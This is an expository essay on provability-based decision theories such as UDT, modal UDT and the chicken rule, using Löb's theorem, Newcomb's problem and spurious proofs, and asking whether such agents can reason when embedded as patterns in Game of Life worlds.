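# Logical inductors and cellular-automaton worlds: a challenge to provability-based decision theories

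## Agents inside the world they reason about

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions. Its standard models place the agent outside the world, which takes an action as input and returns a result, and the agent picks the action with the best result. Provability-based decision theories, which researchers have worked on since about 2010, largely in technical reports and on discussion forums, instead treat the agent as a computer program inside the world it reasons about. The agent ranks its actions by what a formal system proves would follow from each. These theories have worked in small examples, where the world is a short program and one can point to the line that runs the agent. It is much less clear how well they work when the world is specified only by a physical law.

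*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain the difference between the two kinds of agent. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures and look for the presses that score best. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she is part of the world she is trying to improve and is computed by that world's laws. She has no such function to give inputs to. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot hold a full model of it in her head. She is also made of the same stuff as everything around her, so her own decision is another fact about the world that she must reason about.

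### One action, several options

The difficulty is easiest to see in a world without chance. Let U be a program that computes everything that happens in some world and returns a number, the utility, which measures how good the outcome is for the agent. Let A be the agent's program, which U runs at some point to get an action. Neither program takes any input, so A() and U() each have exactly one value. The forum post *What a reduction of “could” could look like* uses this setup and gives the agent the source code of both programs, so the agent has all the information about its situation.

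Suppose the agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, so that U() is 5 if A() = 5, and 10 if A() = 10. The agent should obviously take the ten because ten is more than five, but this reasoning compares two outcomes, only one of which occurs. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) ask what "would happen" if a deterministic procedure selected an action other than the one it does select. They grant that the question looks ill-defined at first, but add that any decision procedure inside an environment faces it.

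Everyday suppositions, such as "If it had rained, they would have cancelled the match", are easier to handle because they are contrary to fact but logically possible. If the program A() returns 10, however, supposing that A() = 5 is like supposing that 7 is even. It contradicts the program's own definition, so it is contrary to logic as well as to fact. Philosophers call this kind of supposition a counterpossible.

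Some counterpossibles seem to make sense. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, the claim that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. One can describe how internet cryptography would fail if P equalled NP, and the description would seem just as apt after someone proved that P does not equal NP. Formal logic cannot capture this intuition. Every statement follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion), so in pure logic no account of what would follow is better than any other.

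The "if" of formal logic doesn't help either. Logicians use the material conditional, which makes "if X, then Y" true whenever X is false or Y is true. Suppose A() = 10. Then "if A() = 5, then U() = 5" is true because A() = 5 is false. For the same reason, the statement remains true if we replace U() = 5 with U() = 0 or U() = 1,000,000.

A comment beneath *What a reduction of “could” could look like* shows that an agent can choose badly even when its beliefs are true. Suppose action 1 yields a utility of 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, but the agent is almost sure that if it takes action 1 it will get 1, and that if it takes action 2 it will get 5. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, which is 995 less than action 1 would have yielded. Both beliefs were true, the first because the agent never took action 1, so scoring them for accuracy would not reveal the error.

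This is why proof is of interest. In simple cases, according to the same post, one can derive what each action would lead to from the world's code alone, without looking at the agent's code. Such a derivation does not depend on which action the agent takes, so it seems to capture the connection between action and outcome that the bare conditional misses. But some proofs an agent might find may not be of this kind.

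People take the ten dollars without any trouble, so one may suspect that the puzzle is an artefact. Demski and Garrabrant agree that people manage, but suggest that the answer looks easy from outside because whoever states the problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, and can therefore put different agents in the same position and compare the results. An agent inside the world can't view the problem this way. Someone who knows she will take the ten may have absurd beliefs about what taking the five would involve ("I'd have to be blind!"), and they do her no harm. Such beliefs become a problem when an agent is about to take the five and the absurd beliefs are about the ten.

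### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the best-known test of how an agent should reason about what would happen if it took each of its possible actions. A very reliable predictor sets out two boxes, and the agent can take both or only the second. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to take both. The predictor fills the boxes before the agent chooses. With a perfect predictor, taking only the second box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000.

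Evidential decision theory ranks actions by expected utility conditional on taking them. It recommends taking only the second box, since doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. Causal decision theory ranks actions only by their effects. It recommends taking both boxes, since the choice cannot change what the second box already holds and the first adds $1,000 either way.

The program U runs A twice, first as the predictor, to decide what goes into the second box, and then to see what the agent takes. Both runs must give the same result, but a causal reasoner holds the first fixed while varying the second, and so considers logically impossible cases. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects,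 it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the opponent cooperates. A causal reasoner treats p as independent of its own move, expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, and so defects whatever the value of p. Its twin does the same, so each gets 1, although both would have got 2 by cooperating. Many decision theorists accept this result and hold that defection is rational even against a copy. Soares and Fallenstein reject it because the two moves are logically connected, even though neither causes the other.

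Evidential decision theory accounts for that connection, but it has other defects, one of which makes it unusable in a world like U. The probability of an outcome O given an action a is the probability of both divided by the probability of a. If the agent knows that it will not take a, this is zero divided by zero.

Hardware can fail, so no real machine is ever quite certain what it will do. This uncertainty makes the division possible, but it doesn't make the result sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Conditional on going right, the agent is broken, and many bad things follow from that. If the agent goes left to avoid those bad things, it has learned nothing about what lies to the right.

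An evidential reasoner can also choose an action because it is good news, even if it doesn't cause a good result. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent with large investments sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the agent perfectly, demands $100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. An evidential reasoner that receives the demand concludes that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. It therefore pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. An agent that always pays loses about $100 million on average, while one that always refuses loses $0.6 million.

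Despite this, the evidential rule is still used. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a theoretical paper on multi-agent learning, adopts it for agents that model themselves as part of their universe. The paper's reasons are that the rule allows forms of cooperation that causal decision theory rules out, and that current machine-learning models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow for causal intervention.

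### Proof, Peano arithmetic and Löb's theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* roughly defines a formal system as a system of axioms with rules of inference that generate new theorems. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it line by line. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. It is about addition and multiplication, but numbers can encode text, and therefore programs and proofs, so PA can express both "A() = 10" and "there is a proof of P in PA". From now on, "P is provable" means the latter. A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so an agent could learn nothing from its proofs.

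It would be convenient if PA could also prove that its own proofs are trustworthy, in other words if for every statement P it proved "if P is provable, then P". Löb's theorem rules this out:

If PA proves "if P is provable, then P", then PA proves P.

So PA can prove "if P is provable in PA, then P" only when it can prove P. Yudkowsky (2020), in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, illustrates this with Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone proved in PA that the conjecture is true if PA proves it, they could turn that into a PA proof of the conjecture. And if PA proved "if 1 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 1 + 2 = 5", it would prove that 1 + 2 = 5.

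The theorem answered a question that the logician Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Kurt Gödel had shown that a sentence asserting its own unprovability is true and has no proof. Henkin asked whether a sentence asserting its own provability is provable. Three years later, Martin Löb proved that every such sentence is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts.

The proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then P". Gödel's methods guarantee that PA has such a sentence. L resembles "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", which seems to prove that Santa Claus exists, but L refers to provability instead of truth, so no paradox arises. The proof assumes that PA proves "if P is provable, then P" and proceeds as follows.

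1. Suppose, reasoning inside PA, that L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable too, because L amounts to that.
2. If L has a proof, PA can check the proof, so "L is provable" is itself provable. Together with step 1 this makes P provable. PA has now established "if L is provable, then P is provable".
3. By assumption PA also proves "if P is provable, then P". Chaining the two gives "if L is provable, then P".
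4. But that is just what L amounts to. PA has therefore proved L.
5. Since PA has proved L, it also proves "L is provable", and with step 3 it proves P.

The same result can be proved without the circular sentence if we take on trust Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. We again assume that PA proves "if P is provable, then P", and add "not P" to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves that P is not provable in PA. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because any contradiction derived from "not P" would yield a proof of P. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system is therefore inconsistent. So "not P" leads to a contradiction, and PA proves P.

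Patrick LaVictoire connects Löb's theorem to decision-making in a passage that MIRI's *New report* (2015) reprints. He says the theorem shows the basic self-reference that arises "when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe". An agent that acts on proofs may be built so that finding a proof of some statement about its action would lead it to act in a way that makes the statement true. If PA can prove this about the agent, Löb's theorem applies, and PA can prove the statement.

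### Two ways of being unsure

Suppose a tossed coin lies hidden under a cup, and someone without a computer is asked whether it landed heads and whether the trillionth decimal digit of pi is a 7. She might reasonably bet at even odds on heads and at nine to one against the 7. Her uncertainty about the coin is empirical, because she cannot find out how it landed by thinking and must lift the cup. The digit, however, follows from the definition of pi, which she already knows, and she is unsure only because she has not done the calculation. Uncertainty of this kind, about statements already settled by what one knows, is called logical uncertainty.

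Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so it cannot represent uncertainty about logical facts. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) observe that the dominant theories of rational choice also assume logical omniscience and that the agent can perform every relevant computation. This is a problem for an agent that knows its own source code, because one relevant computation is A(). The agent would know its action before choosing it, and probabilities conditional on any other action would be undefined. Demski and Garrabrant point out that giving up omniscience reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because an agent with limited computing power may still work out what it is going to do.

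When the agent has the source code of A and U, its uncertainty about them is of the same kind as its uncertainty about the digit of pi. A proof would settle such a question. Without one, the agent might use a probability. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a procedure, called a logical inductor, that assigns probabilities to all statements of a language such as PA's and refines them over time.

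In the examples so far, U calls A by name, so a proof about the outcome can start from that call. A cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow one local rule, has no such call, and the agent is a pattern among the cells. Can an agent in such a world choose by proof? If not, can it choose by learned probabilities?

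## How a decision theory based on proofs chooses an action

*What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Vladimir Slepnev, 2010) proposes an agent that decides by searching for proofs. The agent goes through all proofs up to some maximum length, looking for proofs of action conditionals, which are statements of the form "A() = a implies U() = u". It then takes the action a from the proved conditional with the highest u.

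Slepnev claimed credit only for this formalisation. The idea goes back through Vladimir Nesov's "ambient control" and Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) to Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. As Benson-Tilsen explains in *UDT with known search order* (2014), a UDT agent compares policies, which are rules that assign an action to each possible observation. It calculates the expected utility of the world supposing that its algorithm always follows a given policy, and adopts the policy with the highest result. The theory is "updateless" because the agent judges policies as it would have before observing anything. In this section's examples, the agent observes nothing and acts once, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an action.

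Most of the conditionals that Slepnev's agent proves have false premises, since it takes only one action. Slepnev argued that this is harmless, because the conditional with the highest utility has a true premise, which the agent makes true by acting on it. The agent also can't derive a contradiction from one of the false premises. If it could derive a contradiction from A() = 5, it could also prove that A() = 5 leads to a utility of a billion. It would then take the five, so PA would have proved something false. The agent can't make this argument itself, because it would have to prove that PA is consistent.

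The maximum length is a weak point. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) calls it a magic constant that one cannot derive from the code of U. An agent with no maximum would still have to stop searching at some point, and it might stop after finding a misleading proof but before finding a useful one. He therefore gave the agent a halting oracle, an idealised device that correctly determines whether a given program will ever finish, or halt. A program that searches for a proof of a statement, and halts only if it finds one, halts exactly when the statement is provable. The agent can therefore use the device as a provability oracle, to determine whether a statement has a proof of any length. No computer could do this, but the idealisation lets us ignore how long to search.

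The new algorithm has three steps.

1. For each action a, ask whether PA proves A() ≠ a. If it does for some action, take that action at once.
2. For each action a, find a utility u such that PA proves "A() = a implies U() = u". If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest u found in step 2.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, which Nesov had worked out earlier in 2011. If the agent proves that it won't take some action, the rule tells it to take that action. The rule is meant to prevent such proofs. If PA proves only true statements, it cannot prove A() ≠ a, because the agent would then take action a and make the statement false. The agent therefore never applies the rule.

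### Newcomb's problem

Let A() = 1 mean that the agent takes only the second box, and A() = 2 that it takes both. As before, U runs A twice and returns the money the agent gets. Slepnev shows in two lemmas that the agent takes one box.

By the first lemma, PA proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000" and "A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000". Both proofs use only the code of U. If A() = 1, U puts 1,000,000 in the second box and returns it. If A() = 2, U leaves the second box empty and returns the 1,000 from the first. A() stands for a single number, so the proofs do not separate the prediction from the choice, whereas a causal reasoner would.

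By the second lemma, PA proves no other utility for either action. Suppose PA proved "A() = 1 implies U() = 42". By the first lemma, A() = 1 also implies U() = 1,000,000. U() cannot have both values, so PA would prove A() ≠ 1. The chicken rule would then make the agent return 1, so PA would have proved a falsehood. This cannot happen if PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. The same argument works for A() = 2.

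So the agent finds no action to take in step 1, finds 1,000,000 and 1,000 in step 2, and takes one box in step 3.

PA cannot prove the second lemma, that certain statements have no proof in PA. An inconsistent system proves everything, so if PA proved the lemma, it would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. PA also cannot prove that the agent takes one box. If it proved A() = 1, it would also prove A() ≠ 2, and the chicken rule would make the agent take both boxes. The agent is deterministic, and we can work out what it does if we assume that PA is sound. PA cannot prove it because the oracle, as Slepnev puts it, ensures that determinism is "just out of the formal system's reach".

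This defines the best action for an agent whose other actions are logically impossible as the action that PA proves to be best, if there is one. Slepnev says that the proof carries over easily to the Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of one program. Games between different programs, or with different payoffs for the two players, are much harder, because PA may be unable to prove any utility for some action. A reader suggested giving such an action a utility of 0. Slepnev agreed that the algorithm would then run, but he was reluctant to call its choices optimal.

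### How a proof can make an agent take the five

Without the chicken rule, an agent can fail even when choosing between five and ten dollars. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that spends some time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "A() = 5 implies U() = x, and A() = 10 implies U() = y", where U returns whatever A returns. If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds such a proof and takes the five, although one would expect it to find none and take the ten.

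Let P be the statement "A() = 5 implies U() = 5, and A() = 10 implies U() = 0".

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. Then the agent finds a proof that the five is worth more than the ten, so A() = 5.
3. U returns what A returns, so U() = 5, and the first half of P is true.
4. A() = 10 is false, so it implies everything, and the second half of P is true.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can go through steps 1 to 4 itself, so it proves "if P is provable, then P".
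6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Step 2 assumes that the agent searches long enough to find the proof, so a full version of the argument needs a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Such forms exist, as Barasz, Christiano and colleagues note in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It contains no error, and P is true. But the ten is worth 0 only in the sense that the agent does not take it, and the proof is why it does not. More time to think would not help, since P would remain true and provable.

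Demski and Garrabrant grant that the example is rigged, because the agent takes the five on finding a proof and the ten by default. If the agent treated both actions alike, the result would depend on the order in which it searched for proofs. Benson-Tilsen examines this dependence for agents that have an oracle but no chicken rule. For each action, such an agent uses the oracle to check the possible utilities in a fixed order, and keeps the first one that PA proves the action leads to.

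Suppose the first utility the agent asks about is 0 for the ten and 1 for the five. If PA proved A() ≠ 10, it would also prove "A() = 10 implies U() = 0", so the agent would keep 0 for the ten. For the five it would keep 1 if PA also proved A() ≠ 5, and 5 otherwise. Both are more than 0, so the agent would take the five. We can carry out this reasoning in PA, so PA proves "if A() ≠ 10 is provable, then A() ≠ 10". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A() ≠ 10, and the agent takes the five. If the agent instead asks about 1 first for the ten and 0 first for the five, it takes the ten.

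Looking for short proofs first avoids the trouble in the simple example, where the genuine proofs about the two bills are very short, but it doesn't work in general. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, imagines adding a long computation to the part of U that runs when the agent takes the better action. The genuine proof then has to work through that computation, while the spurious proof stays about as short as before because it only has to show that the agent won't take that action.

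The same post describes an agent that receives proofs from a separate program, checks them, and acts on any valid proof that some action is best. The program searches only for a proof that the worse action is best. If such a proof exists, the program finds it, the agent takes the worse action, and the statement that this action is best becomes vacuously true, as P did. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists. Checking every proof therefore doesn't prevent the agent from taking the worse action if someone else chooses which proofs it sees. The post credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT.

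### What the chicken rule achieves and what it costs

The chicken rule makes step 2 of the argument fail. The code of U gives an easy proof that taking the ten yields 10. If PA also proved that taking the ten yields 0, it would prove that A() ≠ 10, and the agent would take the ten at once. So if PA proved P, the agent would take the ten and get 10, making P false. PA can no longer establish that P is true if provable, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

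Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfactory for several reasons. The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule. The rule also does not carry over easily to agents that use probabilities. Such an agent runs into trouble when it gives some action a probability of zero, so the natural counterpart is to take any action with probability zero. But in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this may only raise the probability from zero to an infinitesimal.

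One reader of Slepnev's 2011 post suggested a less drastic remedy, in which the agent would ignore a conditional if the shortest way to prove it is to disprove its premise or prove its conclusion. Slepnev replied that someone could defeat this test by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Any guarantee of good behaviour would then depend on how the system orders its proofs.

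Another suggestion was to give the agent a small chance of acting at random, so that no action is impossible. This runs into difficulty in Newcomb's problem, where A runs twice and the random event may or may not be the same in both runs. If it is the same, whoever wrote the problem has in effect told the agent where its copies are, which the agent was supposed to find for itself. If the two events are independent, the agent can't learn from them how the prediction depends on its choice, and it ends up with something like causal decision theory.

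Another result of Benson-Tilsen's suggests that this drawback is unavoidable. His agent, which has an oracle and asks its questions in a fixed order, assigns each action either its true utility or the first utility it asks about. It assigns a false utility only if PA proves that the agent won't take the action, in which case PA proves every conditional about the action, including the first one the agent asks about. To be sure of choosing well whatever the true utilities are, the agent must first ask, for every action, about a value at least as high as any possible utility. If PA then proved that the agent won't take the ten, the agent would assign the ten this top value and take it, which cannot happen if PA is sound. An agent that starts with such a value is therefore playing chicken, even though its code contains no rule for doing so.

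### Modal UDT

Slepnev later reformulated the theory in provability logic, which is propositional logic with one additional symbol, □, where □P means that PA proves P. According to *A primer on provability logic*, a formula is a theorem of this logic exactly when PA proves every arithmetical statement of that form. We can therefore reason about what PA proves without dealing with the numbers that encode proofs.

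The logic is especially useful for agents and worlds whose definitions refer to each other. Suppose a formula defines A and mentions A only inside boxes. Then some formula that doesn't mention A satisfies the definition, and all solutions are provably equivalent. A program can find this formula, so we can calculate what an agent with an oracle does without running the oracle.

*Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (cousin_it, 2017) gives a small example in which a sentence A stands for an action and a sentence O stands for a good outcome. A is defined to be true exactly when □(A → O), that is, when PA proves that A implies O. Suppose O is "not A", so the good outcome occurs exactly when A is false. "A implies not A" is equivalent to "not A", so A is true exactly when PA proves "not A". If PA did prove "not A", A would be true and PA would have proved a falsehood. So A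 is false, and the good outcome occurs. If O is instead A itself, PA trivially proves "A implies O", so A is true and the good outcome occurs again.

Barasz and colleagues used this logic to study programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's code. Their program FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots play each other, PA proves that if their mutual cooperation is provable, then both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that both cooperate, so they do. This works even if the two programs are written in different programming languages. The same theorem that makes one agent take the five lets two agents cooperate with no risk that one exploits the other.

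Modal UDT, the version of UDT in provability logic, needs a finite list of actions and a finite list of outcomes ranked from best to worst. It starts with the best outcome and checks, for each action in turn, whether PA proves that taking the action implies that outcome. It takes the first action for which PA proves this. If there is none, it moves on to the second-best outcome, and so on. If no outcome yields such a proof, it takes a default action.

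The agent has no explicit chicken rule because the order of its search has the same effect. If PA proved that the agent does not take some action, it would also prove that this action implies the best outcome, because a false premise implies anything. The agent checks the best outcome first, so it would take the action, unless it had already found another action that PA also proves implies the best outcome. Slepnev's 2011 algorithm needs an explicit rule because it looks for only one utility per action and might find a low one.

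The exception means that modal UDT does not exclude all empty conditionals. Suppose the agent checks the ten before the five, and getting ten dollars is the best outcome. The answer to its first question is yes, and PA can prove this, so PA proves that the agent takes the ten. PA therefore also proves that taking the five would yield ten dollars, but the agent has already chosen the ten. Fallenstein stated the correct guarantee in a comment on the post, which is that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious conditionals.

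### When modal UDT is optimal

Modal UDT does as well as any agent could on a large class of problems if its proof system is strong enough. The problems must be provably extensional, meaning PA proves that the outcome depends only on the agent's action, not on the reasoning behind it. Newcomb's problem qualifies because the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent takes, but a problem that pays an agent for having a particular line in its code doesn't, because two agents could take the same action and be paid differently.

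By the theorem, for every provably extensional problem there is a true axiom that can be added to PA so that modal UDT, searching for proofs in the extended system, gets the best outcome that any agent could get on that problem. One such axiom specifies which outcome each action really leads to. The extended system then proves that the best action leads to the best available outcome, so the search will stop there if it has not stopped already. It could stop earlier only on a proof that some action leads to a better outcome, or that an earlier action leads to the same one. The agent would then take that action and get the proved outcome, because the extended system proves only true statements. Since no action really leads to a better outcome than the best available one, the agent gets the best outcome in either case.

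This version of the theorem is weak, because the added axiom contains the answer to the problem. A stronger version uses axioms that are not about the problem. Let PA+1 be PA with the additional axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 be PA+1 with the additional axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. For each provably extensional problem, there is some n such that modal UDT is optimal when it searches for proofs in PA+n or any later system in the sequence. Systems far enough along the sequence can prove or disprove any given sentence that contains only boxes and logical connectives, which is enough to work out what each action leads to.

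No single system in the sequence is strong enough for every problem. For any version of modal UDT, there is a problem that gives the good outcome to every agent except those that take the same action as that version. The outcome depends only on the agent's action, so the problem is extensional. An agent that always takes the other action gets the good outcome, but the original version of modal UDT always gets the bad one. A version with a stronger proof system can work out what the weaker version does and take the other action. The theorem therefore lets us choose a suitable proof system for each problem, but an agent can't do this if it doesn't know which problem it will face.

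### Whether any other algorithm would do

Benson-Tilsen's result about the order of questions concerns one kind of agent. A more general result shows that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can choose optimally without the chicken rule. The result covers any algorithm that learns about the world only by asking an oracle which action conditionals PA proves, and that reaches a decision whatever consistent set of answers it gets. The worlds are tables that assign a utility to each action, with no upper limit on the utilities. Any such agent that chooses optimally in all these worlds must behave like UDT with the chicken rule. It must check each action in turn, take the first one that PA proves it won't take, and if there is none, take the action with the highest provable utility. Such agents can differ only in the order in which they check the actions.

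To see why, suppose the agent is not committed to taking some action, say pressing a red button, when it learns that PA has proved it won't. PA can prove this from the agent's code. By an argument from Löb's theorem like the one about the ten, PA then proves that the agent does not press the button. The proof doesn't depend on the reward for pressing the button, so we can change the table to make that reward the highest. The agent still doesn't press it, so it is not optimal in the changed world.

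The result also assumes that PA proves some utility for each action. This is trivial for a table, but it often fails when the world contains other agents with oracles. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot rule out that another agent's oracle answers yes to every question. PA may therefore be unable to prove how the other agent will act, and so what any action would lead to. Slepnev found the same limit in games between different programs.

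### Other models of arithmetic as possible worlds

We can use models from logic to describe what these agents are imagining when they consider an action they will not take. A model of PA is any mathematical structure in which all of PA's axioms are true. The ordinary natural numbers are one model, but there are also non-standard models, which contain additional "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. PA proves a statement exactly when the statement is true in every model of PA.

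When an agent checks whether PA proves "A() = 10 implies U() = 10", it is therefore checking whether U() = 10 in every model in which A() = 10. One can think of the models as possible worlds, though only one of them contains the true arithmetic. If the agent takes the five, then A() = 10 is false in the ordinary numbers, but it is still true in some other model unless PA proves A() ≠ 10. The chicken rule guarantees such a model for every action.

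PA does not prove A() ≠ 10, but the sentence "PA proves A() ≠ 10" can be true in a non-standard model, because one of the model's additional numbers counts as the code of a proof. The agent in that model follows the chicken rule and takes the ten. So when an agent considers an action that it won't take, it is considering worlds in which it takes the action because PA "proves" that it won't.

This makes no difference if the outcome depends only on the action, because the ten is worth ten dollars however the agent decides to take it. But suppose the agent must press one of two buttons. The blue button always pays 5. The red button pays 10, unless PA proves that the agent does not press it, in which case it pays 0. PA proves only true statements, so every agent that presses the red button gets 10, but modal UDT, using PA, presses the blue one.

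The reason is again Löb's theorem. Let C be the statement "if the agent presses red, then PA proves that it does not". Suppose PA proves C. Then PA also proves that red pays 0. Now suppose the agent presses red. Blue provably pays 5, so the search stops before it reaches an outcome of 0, and the agent must have found a proof that red pays 10 or that red pays 5. Either proof conflicts with the proof that red pays 0, so together they prove that the agent does not press red. Thus, if the agent presses red, PA proves that it does not, which is C. So C is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem PA proves it. The agent therefore finds a proof that red pays 0 and presses blue.

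Formally, nothing has gone wrong, because PA proves exactly one outcome for each button and the agent chooses the button with the better outcome. The optimality theorem doesn't apply, since the result of pressing the red button depends on what PA can prove about the agent as well as on what the agent does. The Troll Bridge problem uses a similar trap. These cases are hard to dismiss as unfair, because every agent that presses the red button gets 10. The agent is wrong about what would happen if it pressed the red button, because it only considers worlds in which the proofs are strange.

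### What U has to contain

In every example above, U calls A, but the agent doesn't need to know where. Slepnev noted in a comment on his 2011 post that one could replace U with a scrambled program, and the agent would reach the same decision as long as PA proved the two equivalent. The agent would also treat any program that provably returns the same value as A as a copy of itself. But the honest proofs are easy to find only because U's code contains a call to A. To prove that taking the ten yields 10, one replaces the call with 10 and reads off the result. A cellular automaton has no call to replace, so someone would first have to prove which pattern of cells computes A.

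The results also assume that the agent has an oracle, or as much time to search for proofs as it needs. Barasz and colleagues say that their theorems about FairBot and similar programs also hold for searches of limited length, given suitable limits. Slepnev's 2010 algorithm limits its search too, so it could run on an ordinary computer. But when a reader objected that going through all the proofs would take too long even for Newcomb's problem, Slepnev agreed that the algorithm was completely impractical.

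## Finding the agent in a cellular automaton

Four choices define a cellular automaton, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata*:

- a lattice of identical cells, such as a line or a square grid;
- a finite set of states, of which each cell has exactly one at each time step;
- a neighbourhood, meaning the nearby cells that can affect a given cell, which may include the cell itself;
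- an update rule, which takes the states in a cell's neighbourhood at one time step and gives the cell's state at the next.

In the standard case, the rule is deterministic and all cells change at the same time. The encyclopedia's example is a row of students, each with or without a hat. A student wears a hat to the next class if exactly one of the two students next to her is wearing one now. A single hat in the middle of the row starts a surprisingly intricate pattern, although no student looks further than the next seat.

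The best-known cellular automaton is the Game of Life, or Life, which the mathematician John Conway introduced in 1970. It has a square grid of cells that are either live or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, and a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live. Every other cell is dead at the next step. A cell and its neighbours have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of states, so a table with 512 lines would contain all the physics of this world. *The "Life" cellular automaton* (1975), a note filed under the initials JMC, already proposed Life as a simplified model of the world as a whole.

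We can pose a decision problem in Life by letting U be a program that starts with a pattern, applies the rule a fixed number of times, and returns 10 if a certain cell is then live and 5 if it is dead. The code of U contains only the starting pattern, the rule and the final check, with no part labelled as the agent or its action.

### Computers made of gliders

Certain small patterns in Life behave like moving objects. A glider consists of five live cells, and after four steps the same shape reappears one cell further along a diagonal. Steinhart describes the grid as a network of small computers, each of which applies the rule whenever a common clock ticks. The glider is then a pattern of states that passes from one computer to the next, while the cells themselves stay in place.

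Carlini shows in a blog post how to make digital circuits out of gliders. A pattern called a glider gun emits a glider every 30 steps, and a small pattern called an eater destroys gliders and survives. A stream with one glider every 60 steps represents a 1, and the absence of a stream represents a 0. The circuits compute by making streams collide. Depending on how two streams meet, they may destroy each other, or one may remove every second glider from the other.

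A NOT gate turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. Its guns produce an output stream, a blocking stream that would destroy the output, and a guard stream that normally destroys the blocking stream first. With no input, the output leaves the gate. An input stream removes half of the guard's gliders, so some of the blocking gliders get through and stop the output. Carlini builds AND and OR gates on the same principle, along with gates that turn, duplicate or cross streams. Each gate is 270 by 270 cells. The side is a multiple of 30 so that gliders reach the next gate at the right moment. Carlini's program converts circuit diagrams into Life patterns, and one of these patterns adds six and five.

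Gates, wires, a clock and memory are enough to build a general-purpose computer. Conway and two colleagues used these components to prove that Life can compute anything a universal Turing machine can, and Paul Rendell later built a Turing machine in Life. Given enough space and time, some Life pattern can therefore run the agent's program, unless the program needs an oracle, which no finite starting pattern can provide.

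These computers can also be nested. Ghassaei (2020) explains the OTCA metapixel, a large Life pattern that imitates a single cell. In its clock, a stream of small moving patterns pulls a block eight cells at a time and releases a glider with each pull. Its register can be set so that it follows the rule of Life or of any similar automaton. A grid of metapixels can therefore run a second game of Life, and the agent's computer might be a pattern in that second game.

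### What counts as running the agent's program

We can recognise Carlini's adder because we know that a stream stands for a 1 and where to look for the answer. Life's rule specifies neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore describes computation in cellular automata as "in the eye of the beholder", though it also reports evidence that some of the structure is real. The evidence comes from a one-dimensional automaton meant to turn all its cells white if most start white, and black if most start black. James Crutchfield and Melanie Mitchell used an algorithm to divide its history into uniform regions, and treated the boundaries between them as particles. One can predict the automaton's answer from the particles' collisions, without following individual cells. This analysis identifies signals and their interactions, but it does not determine whether they amount to A or to some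 other program.

Several criteria could determine when a region of the grid runs A. A pattern test would require the region to contain the same arrangement of live and dead cells as the agent. An encoding test would require a fixed translation from states of the region into states of the program, with the translated states following A's steps in order. An output test would require only that the region eventually sends out a signal for the value of A(), whatever goes on inside.

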